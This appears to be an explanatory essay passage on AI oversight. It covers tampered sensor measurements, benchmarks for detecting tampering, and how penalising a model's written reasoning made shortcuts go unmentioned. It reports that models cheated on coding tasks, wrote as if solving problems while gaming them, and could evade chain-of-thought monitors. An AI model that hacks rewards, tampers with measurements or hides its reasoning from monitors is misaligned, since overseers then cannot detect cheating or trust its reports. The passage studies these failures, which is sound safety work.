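| Case | Reporter that translates the AI's knowledge | Reporter that imitates a person watching the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera intact | "yes" | "yes" |
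| Diamond gone, camera intact | "no" | "no" |
| Diamond gone, picture in front of camera | "no" | "yes" |

They differ only in the last case, which people would label wrongly. More labels of the same kind do not help, and mistaken labels from tampered cases favour the imitator. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

The problem is easier to test with several independent sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four text datasets for this purpose. In each, several measurements are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. The task is to separate real successes from tampering among examples where every measurement is positive, without labels for the difficult cases. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. Such a benchmark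 cannot include tampering that nobody has thought of, because its makers must know the true answers they withhold from the detector.

### Penalising written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a judge more to observe. *CoT Monitoring*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes how this text revealed that a model was cheating on a task to repair a code repository. Penalising the model whenever such a passage appears would make the penalty depend on the visible sign of cheating instead of the cheating itself.

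*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to the safety of its language model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run of this kind, which put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

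The 61% measures words, not shortcuts. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, 100 at the start became 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was improving.

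Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less. It is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, because the quoted passage gives no shortcut rate for the comparison run, and shortcuts might have become more common without that pressure. The figures also do not show that the model intended to hide anything, because a learning algorithm that penalises certain words will make them rarer whether or not the model represents a reason for avoiding them. The run with the pressure was also small and not part of any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts.

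Training pressures other than a penalty on reasoning can also make a model's text misrepresent its behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original outputs, models learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem. When a model does not mention its shortcuts, a reader therefore cannot tell from the text alone which training pressure caused the omission.

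Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This keeps the model's reasoning useful as evidence, although Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a reason to, while performing somewhat worse on hard tasks. Li and colleagues do train against a monitor, with good results so far. The difference may lie in what their monitor reads. An agent can stop writing about a forbidden tool and keep using it, but a complete record will still show the tool calls unless the agent can edit it.
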